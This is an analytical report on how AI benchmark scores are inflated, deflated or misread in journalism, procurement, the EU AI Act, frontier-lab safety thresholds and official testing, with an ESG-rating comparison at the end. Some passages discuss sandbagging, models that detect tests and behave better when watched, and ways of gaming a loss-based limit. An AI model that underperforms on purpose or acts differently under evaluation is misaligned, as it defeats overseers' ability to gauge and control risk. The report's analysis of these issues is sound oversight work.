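Reporters who cover AI also rely heavily on companies for subjects and sources. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen studied 760 articles from six British news outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study did not check whether the articles were accurate, and it predates ChatGPT. Kapoor and Narayanan later read more than 50 articles for *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* (2022), and one of the pitfalls they list is treating company spokespeople as neutral parties. They selected articles to illustrate problems, so their work cannot show how common these problems are.

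### Reporters who checked the numbers

Some reporters have exposed score changes that companies did not announce. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that several scores had changed within hours. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1's score fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83% by the next day, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. A later copy of the post shows Fable 5.1 at 87.8% again.

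The changes look smaller when counted in problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems, and the percentages match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers for Fable 5.1, against 40 for Astra. The difference of four problems between 36 and 32 doubled Astra's lead from 9.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Readers who saw only the percentages could not tell how few problems were involved.

Forlini's article did not prove gaming. OpenAI said it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimates, and some of the changes raised rivals' scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes were normal but that companies should explain them. In at least one case, the setup was the problem, because OpenAI had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5% using a reasoning level that customers could not buy. After the article appeared,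 the post showed the lower figure again.

Press coverage also helped publicise the substitution behind Llama 4's Arena rating and the leak in Soofi S's training data. In both cases, as with o3, reporters used what outsiders had found first. Forlini needed only archived web pages. These let a reporter catch a changed score without running the benchmark, but they don't help when a company publishes an inflated score and never changes it.

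## How do companies and public agencies use scores when they buy AI?

Companies look at benchmark scores when they buy AI, mainly to decide which models to try. It is much less clear how often a score determines which one they buy. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes an imaginary engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the model, unaware that OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

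The surveys, government documents and legal cases discussed below do not show that a gamed score decided any real purchase. This may still happen without being documented, since buyers seldom publish their reasons for choosing a model and cannot report an inflated score if they never learn of it.

### What 100 technology chiefs said

Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers (CIOs) as evidence that benchmark scores have become "a routine input to model selection". This is probably the survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) described in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The firm surveyed CIOs in 15 industries and spoke to more than two dozen buyers.

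Wang and colleagues found that companies were increasingly using outside benchmarks such as the Arena "as an initial filter for model selection". They compared this to the Magic Quadrants of the research firm Gartner, charts that many companies use to sort software vendors. The article's text gives no figure for the trend. Companies still relied on their own test questions and on feedback from staff, and one buyer said of the public benchmarks that "you still need to assess yourself". Ganhotra's "routine input" is therefore a fair summary, but the survey doesn't support the claim that scores decide purchases.

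The survey data are from 8 May 2025, soon after the dispute over Llama 4 and the Arena. That was too early to show whether the dispute made buyers more sceptical.

The survey's next edition, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), discloses that a16z, which ran the survey, is an investor in OpenAI. That is a reason to be cautious about the survey's market shares, but less clearly a reason to doubt its findings on benchmarks. The 2026 edition did not sample its respondents at random, and it may over-represent companies that are advanced in using AI. If the 2025 survey recruited people the same way, its respondents may test models more carefully than the average buyer does.

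These buyers considered more than scores. In 2025, security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy, and one respondent said that most models were now good enough for most tasks, which made price matter more. For their most visible or demanding applications, companies usually preferred leading models from well-known brands. In the 2026 edition, 65% preferred to buy from established suppliers where possible, because of trust, easier procurement and a better fit with existing systems. A high score doesn't directly provide any of these, although it may help to build a brand.

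### From the shortlist to the contract

For a large purchase, the buyer often draws up a shortlist and then holds a tender, in which suppliers submit competing offers. The buyer may then try out the best candidates before signing a contract.

An unchecked score can probably do the most harm when a buyer draws up a shortlist. Suppose a company tries only models that score at least 65% on the 200-question test. The model with the leaked questions gets in with 68%, although its true score is 60%, while the company excludes a rival that scored 64% without leaked questions. A trial may then show that the first model is worse than advertised, but the company will not learn that the excluded rival was better.

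In a tender, a buyer can treat a score as proof that a product meets a minimum requirement, or award points for it. Either way, the supplier provides the score unless the buyer runs the test.

A trial on the buyer's own work is the best chance to catch an inflated score, because leaked benchmark questions don't help a model do that work. But small trials are noisy. If a model completes 30 of 50 tasks, its success rate is 60% with a standard error of about 7 points. Even if the tasks are as hard as the benchmark's, this result is consistent with an advertised 68%. The trial would still be useful if it showed which kinds of task the model fails.

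Trials also take time, and a newer model may appear before they end. Ryan Palmer works on AI at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for US federal agencies. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), he argues that rapid progress in AI can make lengthy trials moot. But buyers who skip the trial rely more on published scores.

A company may find it hard to switch models after it signs a contract. One executive told Wang and colleagues that all the company's prompts were tuned for OpenAI's models, so switching could take a lot of engineering time. Using several suppliers offers some protection. In the 2026 edition, 81% of companies were using or testing at least three model families.

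Buyers sometimes choose an AI supplier without holding a competition that scores could influence. Bruce (2026) reported in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* that in October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services planned to give Anthropic a contract without competing bids, to keep its Claude models available to staff after a $1 government deal expired. Benchmark scores may have influenced the department's original choice of Claude, but staff were already using it when the department planned this contract.

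### How public agencies test models

The White House budget director's guidance to US federal agencies, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), advises them to look beyond suppliers' claims and seek demonstrations and tests in conditions close to real use, including on their own networks. It also encourages them to define the performance they need so that they can assess suppliers' claims before awarding a contract.

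This is sound advice against inflated scores, but agencies "should" seek such tests only "where practicable", so a busy office can decide that a test isn't practicable. The guidance doesn't cover AI for national security systems, or common products such as word processors that merely include some AI. It applies to tenders issued from the end of September 2025.

GSA does some of the testing centrally. It runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can use models from several companies, and has promoted it as a way to explore models before deciding what to buy. FedScoop reports that each model goes through three evaluations before it becomes available there. One covers safety, including hate speech, and another how well the model answers questions. In the third, known as red-teaming, testers attack the model to find weaknesses.

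Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, explained part of the method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech*. Testers run the model without a system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's question), then with a normal one, and then with one designed to provoke bad behaviour. Whitman also hoped to check whether models perform as well as their developers had advertised to agencies. Few other buyers have the staff for this kind of testing.

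GSA approves "families" of models that pass its tests, and Whitman spoke of evaluating Grok 3 and Grok 4 together. Models in a family can differ a lot in ability, so an agency would still need to know which ones GSA tested and how each performed.

In March 2026 GSA announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, would help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. The two also planned checklists for other agencies. Most purchasing offices lack the skill to read a benchmark properly, and a checklist could at least prompt them to ask who measured a score.

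Palmer told FedScoop that GSA handles the "boring" work of acquisition and testing so that agencies can start using AI quickly. However, a mistake in GSA's tests affects every agency that relies on them, much as an error in one score spreads to every website that copies it, whereas a mistake in an agency's own trial would affect only that agency. GSA's tests are still likely to be better than most agencies could manage alone, and agencies can add a small trial of their own.

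GSA's new contract clause, effective 19 October 2026, gives the government some protection after the purchase. The government may run automated assessments of a model for truthfulness, safety and other factors, and may suspend its use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Suppliers have seven days to report any change that materially degrades the model's performance. They would not have to report a score that was inflated from the start under this requirement, because the model would not have changed, so the government would have to find the problem through its own assessments.

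Germany's state-owned printing company, the Bundesdruckerei, has published a benchmark called MÖVE that other public bodies can consult. It rates more than 50 language models on performance, security and democratic values, according to *MÖVE-Benchmark geht online* (Bundesdruckerei, 2026). The company worked with the federal cybersecurity office BSI and the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC. Developers have little to gain from gaming MÖVE while it is a new research project, but they would have more to gain if public bodies began to choose suppliers by their MÖVE results.

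### A tender with 30 points for a benchmark

Suppose a public body awards up to 30 of 100 points for the score on the 200-question test, and the other 70 for price, security and a trial. Supplier A's model has a true score of 60% and supplier B's has 64%. On the other criteria, A earns 54 points and B earns 55. A third supplier, C, scores 50% on the test and is far behind on everything else.

The simplest rule multiplies the percentage score by 0.3. A then gets 18 points for the benchmark and B gets 19.2, so B wins by 74.2 to 72. To overcome the 2.2-point gap, A's score would have to rise by more than 2.2/0.3, or about 7.3 percentage points, which takes 15 more correct answers. With the leak from the earlier example, A would get 16 more and win by 74.4 to 74.2.

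The calculation is the same as for a composite index, with a weight of 30%. If B were 10 tender points ahead, A would need more than 33 percentage points of inflation to overtake B. That would put A's score above 93%, which would look suspicious.

The amount of inflation that A needs also depends on how the tender converts scores into points.

| Conversion rule | A's honest total | B's total | Inflation A needs to win |
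|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage score × 0.3 | 72.0 | 74.2 | more than 7.3 points |
| Best score gets 30, others in proportion to it | 82.1 | 85.0 | more than 6.2 points |
| Best score gets 30, worst gets 0, others in between | 75.4 | 85.0 | more than 4.5 points |

Under the last rule, B has its largest lead when no score is inflated, but A needs the least inflation to overtake it. The rule spreads 30 tender points over the 14 percentage points between C and B, so each percentage point is worth about 2.1 tender points instead of 0.3. Once A's score passes B's, A receives the full 30 points and B starts to lose points. C also affects the result, even though it cannot win, because its low score sets the bottom of the scale.

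Luck could also change the winner. If the suppliers took a new test of 200 questions and their results were independent, A would win about 1 time in 15 under the first rule and nearly 1 time in 5 under the last rule.

A may not need a leak to win. If the tender doesn't say how many attempts a model gets per question, A could report the 84% it gets with two. If B still reports its score from a single attempt, A would win easily under all three rules.

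### Legal cases over accuracy claims

Sellers sometimes give customers accuracy figures they cannot support. US authorities have settled at least three such cases, all involving companies' claims about their own products rather than scores on public AI benchmarks.

| Company and product | Claim | Authority's finding or allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | Over 98% accuracy | About 53% on non-academic AI-written text |
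| IntelliVision, facial recognition | One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Not among the 100 best algorithms on one measure in NIST's tests |
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital patients' records | Fewer than 1 "severe hallucination" per 100,000 | "Likely inaccurate" |

Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing text, but the model behind its detector was trained to classify only academic writing, according to *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. At 98% accuracy, the detector would miss about 2 of every 100 AI-written texts. At 53%, which is hardly better than chance, it would miss about 47.

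The FTC alleged that Workado lacked reliable evidence for its claim, so its case did not depend on anyone having gamed a test. The detector may have done much better on academic text. Under the order, now final, Workado must have reliable evidence before it makes claims about accuracy. It must also describe that evidence on its website and email eligible customers about the settlement. Customers who get the email can reconsider their purchase, but buyers who relied on an inflated benchmark score may never learn that it was wrong.

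IntelliVision sold its software to manufacturers, who built it into products such as home security systems. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* alleges that, in presentations to these manufacturers, the company claimed its software had one of the highest accuracy rates. NIST had tested IntelliVision's algorithms and published the results. By December 2023, none of them ranked in the top 100 for false non-match rate, which is how often a system fails to recognise that two pictures show the same person.

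The ranking does not show how often the software failed. Another IntelliVision algorithm did somewhat better in a different NIST test, in which systems search for a face in a database, ranking 74th and 95th in two categories, according to Biometric Update. Those places are still hard to reconcile with the sales claim. The FTC also alleged that the company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, rather than on millions of faces as advertised. The FTC later finalised a settlement.

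IntelliVision's customers could have checked the accuracy claim without running their own tests, because NIST's results were on a public website. The complaint doesn't say whether any of them looked, or whether they would have chosen another supplier.

Pieces sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions for staff. The Texas Attorney General's Office said that at least four major Texas hospitals were supplying patient data to the product, and that the company's figures "may have deceived hospitals". Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces denied misrepresenting its error rate and that the agreement involved no financial settlement. The case is weaker evidence of a false number than Workado's, where the FTC cited a measured rate.

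A hospital could still have asked how Pieces arrived at such a low rate. If the rate is per summary and the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding no severe errors in n summaries would be (1 − 1/100,000)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 300,000, so Pieces would have needed about that many error-free checks to support its claim with 95% confidence. If the rate is per sentence or per fact, the same number of checks would cover far fewer summaries, but the claim would also be weaker. According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, an article by the law firm Kelley Drye, the agreement requires Pieces to explain what its accuracy figures mean or have a third party substantiate them.

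## How do scores enter official reports, laws and safety decisions?

Officials read benchmark scores in yearly reports on AI, and EU law accepts them as evidence that a model needs stricter rules. Developers also use them to judge whether a model has become dangerous. A company may prefer a low score if a high one could bring stricter rules or delay a release, so a score that is too low can matter as much as an inflated one.

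### What the AI Index prints

The *AI Index Report 2026* is the latest edition of a yearly survey of AI by Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute. Its chapter on technical performance uses scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company announcements. Stanford HAI notes that some models did worse in independent tests than their developers had reported, but on the next page it states that it "assumes that company-reported results are accurate".

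Many of the charts don't depend on the assumption, because they use outside measurements. The GPQA Diamond results, for example, come from Epoch AI, and the SWE-bench Verified results come from the benchmark's own leaderboard, limited to runs with the same agent software. But the chapter also has a timeline of model releases, with scores that look like the developers' own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore has two scores on SWE-bench Verified, at least 77.2% in the timeline and 71.4% in the chart. The gap is about 29 of the test's 500 problems, and anyone can cite the AI Index for either score.

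Some press coverage also dropped the label from another SWE-bench figure. Stanford HAI reports that performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025, and the chapter explains earlier on the same page that these are percentages of a human baseline. The best model in the later chart solved 76.8% of the problems, so the baseline is probably around 80%. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports a jump "from 60 to nearly 100 percent", which suggests that AI had solved almost every problem, although nearly a quarter remained unsolved. AI Accelerator Institute's *The age of AI evangelism is over*, written for business readers, keeps the words "of the human baseline".

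Stanford HAI warns readers about contamination, gaming and faulty tests, but may have mislabelled a number in one of these warnings. The chapter's highlights mention "error rates up to 42%", a figure for the school mathematics test GSM8K. The axis of the chart behind this figure is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turn out to be faulty. If it means that here, 42% is the error rate among questions selected because they looked faulty, and the rate for the whole test is probably much lower. Soofi S and Nemotron 3 Nano both scored about 86% on GSM8K, which would be surprising if 42% of its questions were invalid.

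Governments are likely to take more interest in the gap between American and Chinese models. Stanford HAI describes it as "effectively closed" and puts the American lead at 2.7%. That percentage is the top American model's 39-point lead on the Arena divided by the top Chinese model's rating of 1,464. But Arena ratings have no natural zero, so the percentage has no clear meaning. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any predicted win rate. The predicted win rate is a more useful figure. By the Arena's formula, voters would prefer the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons.

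Legislators also hear evidence that doesn't come from benchmarks. Rinehart (2026) cited workplace studies in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, titled *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*. In one study, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support agents by 14%. In another, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Such studies have weaknesses, including small samples, but they measure the work itself, so having seen a benchmark's answers doesn't improve a model's results.

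### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly that the models could cause large-scale harm. A model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators may establish with technical methods "including indicators and benchmarks".

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), so often no benchmark is necessary. Benchmarks matter more below that threshold, where the European Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, can still put a model in the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

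Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk. They include the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power and the kinds of input and output, as well as benchmarks and other evaluations of the model's capabilities. The annex sets no threshold score for benchmarks. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so one inflated score need not decide the matter. It also states that benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk, but does not specify who decides whether a given benchmark qualifies.

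The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has examined that problem. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor records of how people made the test data, benchmarks that don't measure what they claim to, and gaming. Scores on some safety benchmarks also correlate strongly with general ability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one.

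The review is more useful as a list of what can go wrong with benchmarks than as a measure of how often it does. Eriksson and colleagues started from one critical article, followed the references to and from it, and kept only publications mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks, so a benchmark that worked well had little chance of being included.

The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) recommends clear documentation and tests that change over time, to prevent gaming and contamination. It concludes that policymakers should help assess which benchmarks can be trusted. This assessment is probably the most important step for Annex XIII, because a developer whose model is just below the compute threshold may want it to look weak. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can program a model to do badly on a test, a practice known as *sandbagging*.

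The Commission would also need a way to turn many scores into one judgement. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Joint Research Centre, proposes principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that best capture how models differ. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so one or a few of these sums can stand in for general ability. An inflated score would change a sum in proportion to the score's weight.

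The definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, so an inflated score for the leading model can change which other models face stricter rules. Suppose regulators drew the line at 90% of the leading model's score on the 200-question test. If the leader's true score is 60%, the line should be at 54%. Leaked questions raise the leader's score to 68% and the line to 61.2%. A rival that scores 58% without leaked questions would then avoid the stricter rules, although it should be subject to them.

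### Scores as risk thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes how some developers link test results to decisions about releasing a model. They publish safety frameworks that name capabilities that would be too dangerous without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical skills make and deploy biological weapons, and then test their models for those capabilities. In one possible test, novices carry out a simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and testers compare their success rates.

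Suppose a developer adds costly safeguards to any model that scores 65% or more on the 200-question test. A model with a true score of 60% gets 68% because of leaked questions, so the developer adds safeguards it doesn't need, which wastes money and may delay a useful product. Another model has a true score of 70%, but the test wrongly rejects right answers on a tenth of the questions. It scores about 63%, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. Deflated scores like this are usually worse for public safety, although buyers have more to fear from inflated ones.

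A dangerous model can also score below the threshold by chance. A model with a true score of 68% has about a 1 in 6 chance of scoring below 65% on 200 questions. The developer would have to act on any score of 59.5% or more to have at most about a 5% chance of missing a model whose true score is exactly 65%. This would cause more false alarms, since a model with a true score of 60% would trigger the safeguards more than half the time.

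*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an OpenAI audit, judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken. It states that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe enough to use in a particular way. Evaluation results also inform decisions under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Some broken tasks rejected working code and others accepted incomplete fixes, so OpenAI couldn't assume the errors were on the cautious side. The audit gives no example of a safety decision that went wrong because of them.

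The test setup can cause errors as large as those from faulty questions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, chose SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard, partly to "ground AI safety discussions". *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares CAIS's results from a single setup shared by all models with the developers' own scores. CAIS also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, the company's agent software.

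| Model | Developer's score | Codex | Common setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | – | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | – | 51.4% |

There is a good case for using the common setup to compare models, and it ranks Claude Opus 4.6 above GPT-5.4, reversing the order in the developers' scores. But it would be a poor basis for ruling out a risk, because anyone who ran GPT-5.4 nano in Codex would get results about 15 points higher than in the common setup. The best result a determined user could achieve is more relevant to a safety threshold, so a generous setup can be the right choice there even though it would be unfair in an advertisement.

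Even a careful tester can use a setup that is too weak. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that models' performance improved significantly after Epoch upgraded its agent software, test environments and output limits in February 2026. Its earlier scores had understated what these models could do.

The model's behaviour is another source of error. The International AI Safety Report is an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, reports that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is, and adding more questions will not correct for that.

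### Did the score decide anything?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a score decided a release, because developers keep many of the relevant tests private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own tests of AI research ability. Later that year, METR got extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. The secrecy may be justified, but it prevents other researchers from checking those scores for leaks or faulty tasks.

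Some of Anthropic's figures do become public. The blogger thezvi quotes several in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the company's August 2026 report. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, an unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The high score alone doesn't establish why Model 2 wasn't released. The blogger gives several possible reasons, including that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal work.

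Anthropic has also used a composite index of capability to look for faster progress. A comment on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 points above the trend of its earlier models. The trend rises by 13.6 points a year, so the difference equals about 27 days of progress, which Anthropic considered within the margin of error. If the latest of the eight earlier models had inflated scores, the trend would be too steep, and Anthropic could mistake a real acceleration for normal progress.

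Critics disagree about whether this kind of process works, even when its results are acceptable. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model of that name under the company's third level of safeguards, but thought the process behind such decisions was "breaking down".

### A limit that rewards a bad result

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. They would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. It is the average of −ln p over all pieces of the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A lower loss is better, so a developer could stay within the limit by making its result look worse.

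Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but describes three drawbacks. One is that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and get feedback. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

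*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports three objections from Kaplan to a limit on loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's capability index, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also objects that developers could make the loss look worse at almost no cost, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions.

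In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest how such gaming might work. A developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter "Z". It would presumably predict any text containing a Z very badly. If 0.5% of the pieces of text contain the letter, and the loss on each is 10 units higher than normal, the average loss rises by 0.005 × 10, or 0.05 units. Yet the model could be just as good at mathematics or programming. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

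According to 凤凰网, Kaplan also wants developers to track measures such as a model's overall capability after training and its ability to evade monitoring. Measuring capability after training would cover reinforcement learning, but a capability index built from benchmarks would bring back the problems of leaked questions and faulty tests. It would also give developers a reason to make their models underperform on the tests in the index.

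### Governments that run their own tests

A government can avoid relying on developers' scores by testing models itself. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST centre that later began helping US agencies test models, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and others CAISI had built privately with universities and other agencies, which makes the results harder to dismiss.

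NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. It also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

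The tester was not neutral, however. The Trump administration had already told CAISI, in its AI Action Plan, to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement calls them "adversary AI". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The administration held this view before the tests, so Lutnick was using the scores to support an existing policy. The scores may still have influenced companies that were deciding whether to use DeepSeek.

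Lutnick's claim and Stanford HAI's finding that the gap between the two countries had effectively closed seem to conflict because they rest on different measurements. Stanford HAI used Arena votes from about five months later, and its top Chinese model was not from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's best model was 79 points behind the American leader, so it would lose about 61% of direct comparisons. Arena voters also judge mostly ordinary conversations, where a weakness in cybersecurity may never show. An official could cite a sound measurement to argue either that China had caught up or that it was far behind.

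Official testing has continued. NIST reports a joint exercise by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and is launching a programme to give researchers a sequestered testbed, which would presumably keep the test material private. In 2026 the UK institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones". According to the Substack post *How good is Mythos?*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in at least one of its 10 attempts.

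Counting a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds would make a product in a sales brochure look more reliable than it is. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The method is more reasonable for a test of attacking ability, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

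## Do people act on a wrong rating? Evidence from ESG ratings

Some investors act on a wrong ESG rating. Researchers can show this because rating firms sometimes change a company's rating when nothing about the company has changed.

It is usually hard to tell whether investors are reacting to a rating or to the events behind it. If an oil company's rating and share price both fall after a spill, investors may be reacting to the spill and ignoring the rating. But a rating can also move because the rating firm has changed its method or added companies to a comparison group. Researchers call this a mechanical change. If investors then buy or sell the affected shares, and nothing else happened to those companies at the time, they must be reacting to the rating.

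### A scale turned upside down

In September 2018 Sustainalytics, one of the largest rating firms, launched a new ESG rating. Both the old and new ratings run from 0 to 100, but the new one measures risk, so a high number is now bad instead of good. The old rating compared a company with others in its industry, while the new one compares it with all companies. Morningstar and Yahoo! Finance, two websites popular with private investors, kept showing the old rating until October 2019, when they switched to the new one.

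Microsoft and Shell both had an old rating of 75. Microsoft's dropped to 13.8, which meant low risk, and Shell's to 34, which meant high risk. If Sustainalytics had only flipped the scale by subtracting each old rating from 100, a company at 80 would have dropped by 60 points and a company at 60 by only 20, so the best companies would have seemed to worsen the most. The actual changes didn't follow this pattern exactly, because Sustainalytics also reassessed the risks. Still, the furniture maker Herman Miller had the largest drop and moved up from third place to first.

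Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon (2022), in *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance*, studied how the switch on the two websites affected 2,310 US-listed companies, 94% of which got a lower number. For each share, they estimated the return to expect from general market movements and subtracted it from the actual return. They then compared this abnormal return in the three months before and after the switch, using an equation of the form

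abnormal return = γ × (rating change × after) + company effect + industry-and-month effect + error,

where "after" is 1 from October 2019 and 0 before. If investors took a lower number for bad news, γ should be positive, and it was. A rating change that was lower by one standard deviation reduced the abnormal return by 1.08 percentage points a month.

Some of these companies may have deserved a worse rating under the new method, so Rzeźnik and colleagues repeated the test with companies whose number had fallen but whose rank among all companies was the same or better. The effect was about as large. They could also rule out most real news as the cause, because Sustainalytics had been calculating the new rating for a year before the websites showed it. That rating changed by less than 5 points for 98.6% of the shares between the three months before the switch and the three months after.

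Private investors seem to have caused much of the effect. The number of Robinhood trading app customers who held a given stock, adjusted for trading volume, fell by 8% of its average for each standard deviation. Large institutions and mutual funds did not noticeably change their holdings. Short sellers, who profit when a price falls, reduced their bets against the shares that private investors were selling. The companies with the largest drops bought back some of their own shares, apparently because they thought the shares were cheap.

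The institutions' muted reaction is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because many had probably made any adjustment before the websites switched. They could buy the new ratings directly from Sustainalytics for a year beforehand.

In November 2019, abnormal returns for the quarter of companies with the largest drops had fallen 2.5 points further than those of the rest, but by the end of February 2020 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Rzeźnik and colleagues interpret this as investors correcting their mistake, but their 2022 paper is better evidence that the selling stopped than that prices fully recovered. Returns can go back to normal without the price recovering. A share that falls 1% a month behind its peers for three months and then moves with them stays about 3% behind. The start of the Covid-19 crash in late February also made differences harder to detect.

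The study has gone through several versions. The first, *The Salience of ESG Ratings for Stock Pricing* (Pelizzon, Rzeznik and Weiss-Hanley, 2021), described the private investors as "(potentially) confused". Rzeźnik and colleagues last revised the online abstract in September 2025. *Management Science* has since published the paper, according to a June 2026 press release from Schulich, the Toronto business school where Rzeźnik teaches.

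| Version | Loss per standard deviation | Large institutions | Mutual funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.12 points a month | Holdings unchanged | ESG funds' holdings unchanged |
| 2022 | 1.08 points a month | Holdings unchanged | Holdings unchanged |
| Abstract revised in 2025 | Not stated | Traded against private investors | No effect |
| Press release on the published paper | Not stated | Often traded against less sophisticated investors | Not mentioned |

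The main finding has held up, but the finding about institutions has changed. In the earlier versions institutions did not take part, while in the later ones they helped to correct the price.

Sustainalytics and Morningstar had explained the new scale in articles and videos before the websites switched to it. The websites had also changed the label from "ESG" to "ESG Risk". Private investors apparently ignored both the explanations and the new label. The effect was smaller for companies that also had a public rating from MSCI, a rival firm, perhaps because investors who saw a second rating had a reason to doubt the first.

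*The Irrelevance of Environmental, Social, and Governance Disclosure to Retail Investors*, another study of Robinhood's customers, is harder to reconcile with these results. It reports that the customers traded no differently on days when companies issued ESG press releases, although they reacted to other company news. They may respond more readily to a number than to text. Or few of them may have followed ESG at all, in which case some of the selling in 2019 had another cause.

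### Higher ratings without better conduct

Mutual funds have fallen for a different kind of mechanical change. In 2015 the rating firm now called Refinitiv began to expand its US coverage from about 1,000 large companies to about 3,000, most of the new ones smaller. Refinitiv scores companies relative to their industry, using the formula

score = (companies that do worse + 0.5 × companies that do equally well) / all companies with data,

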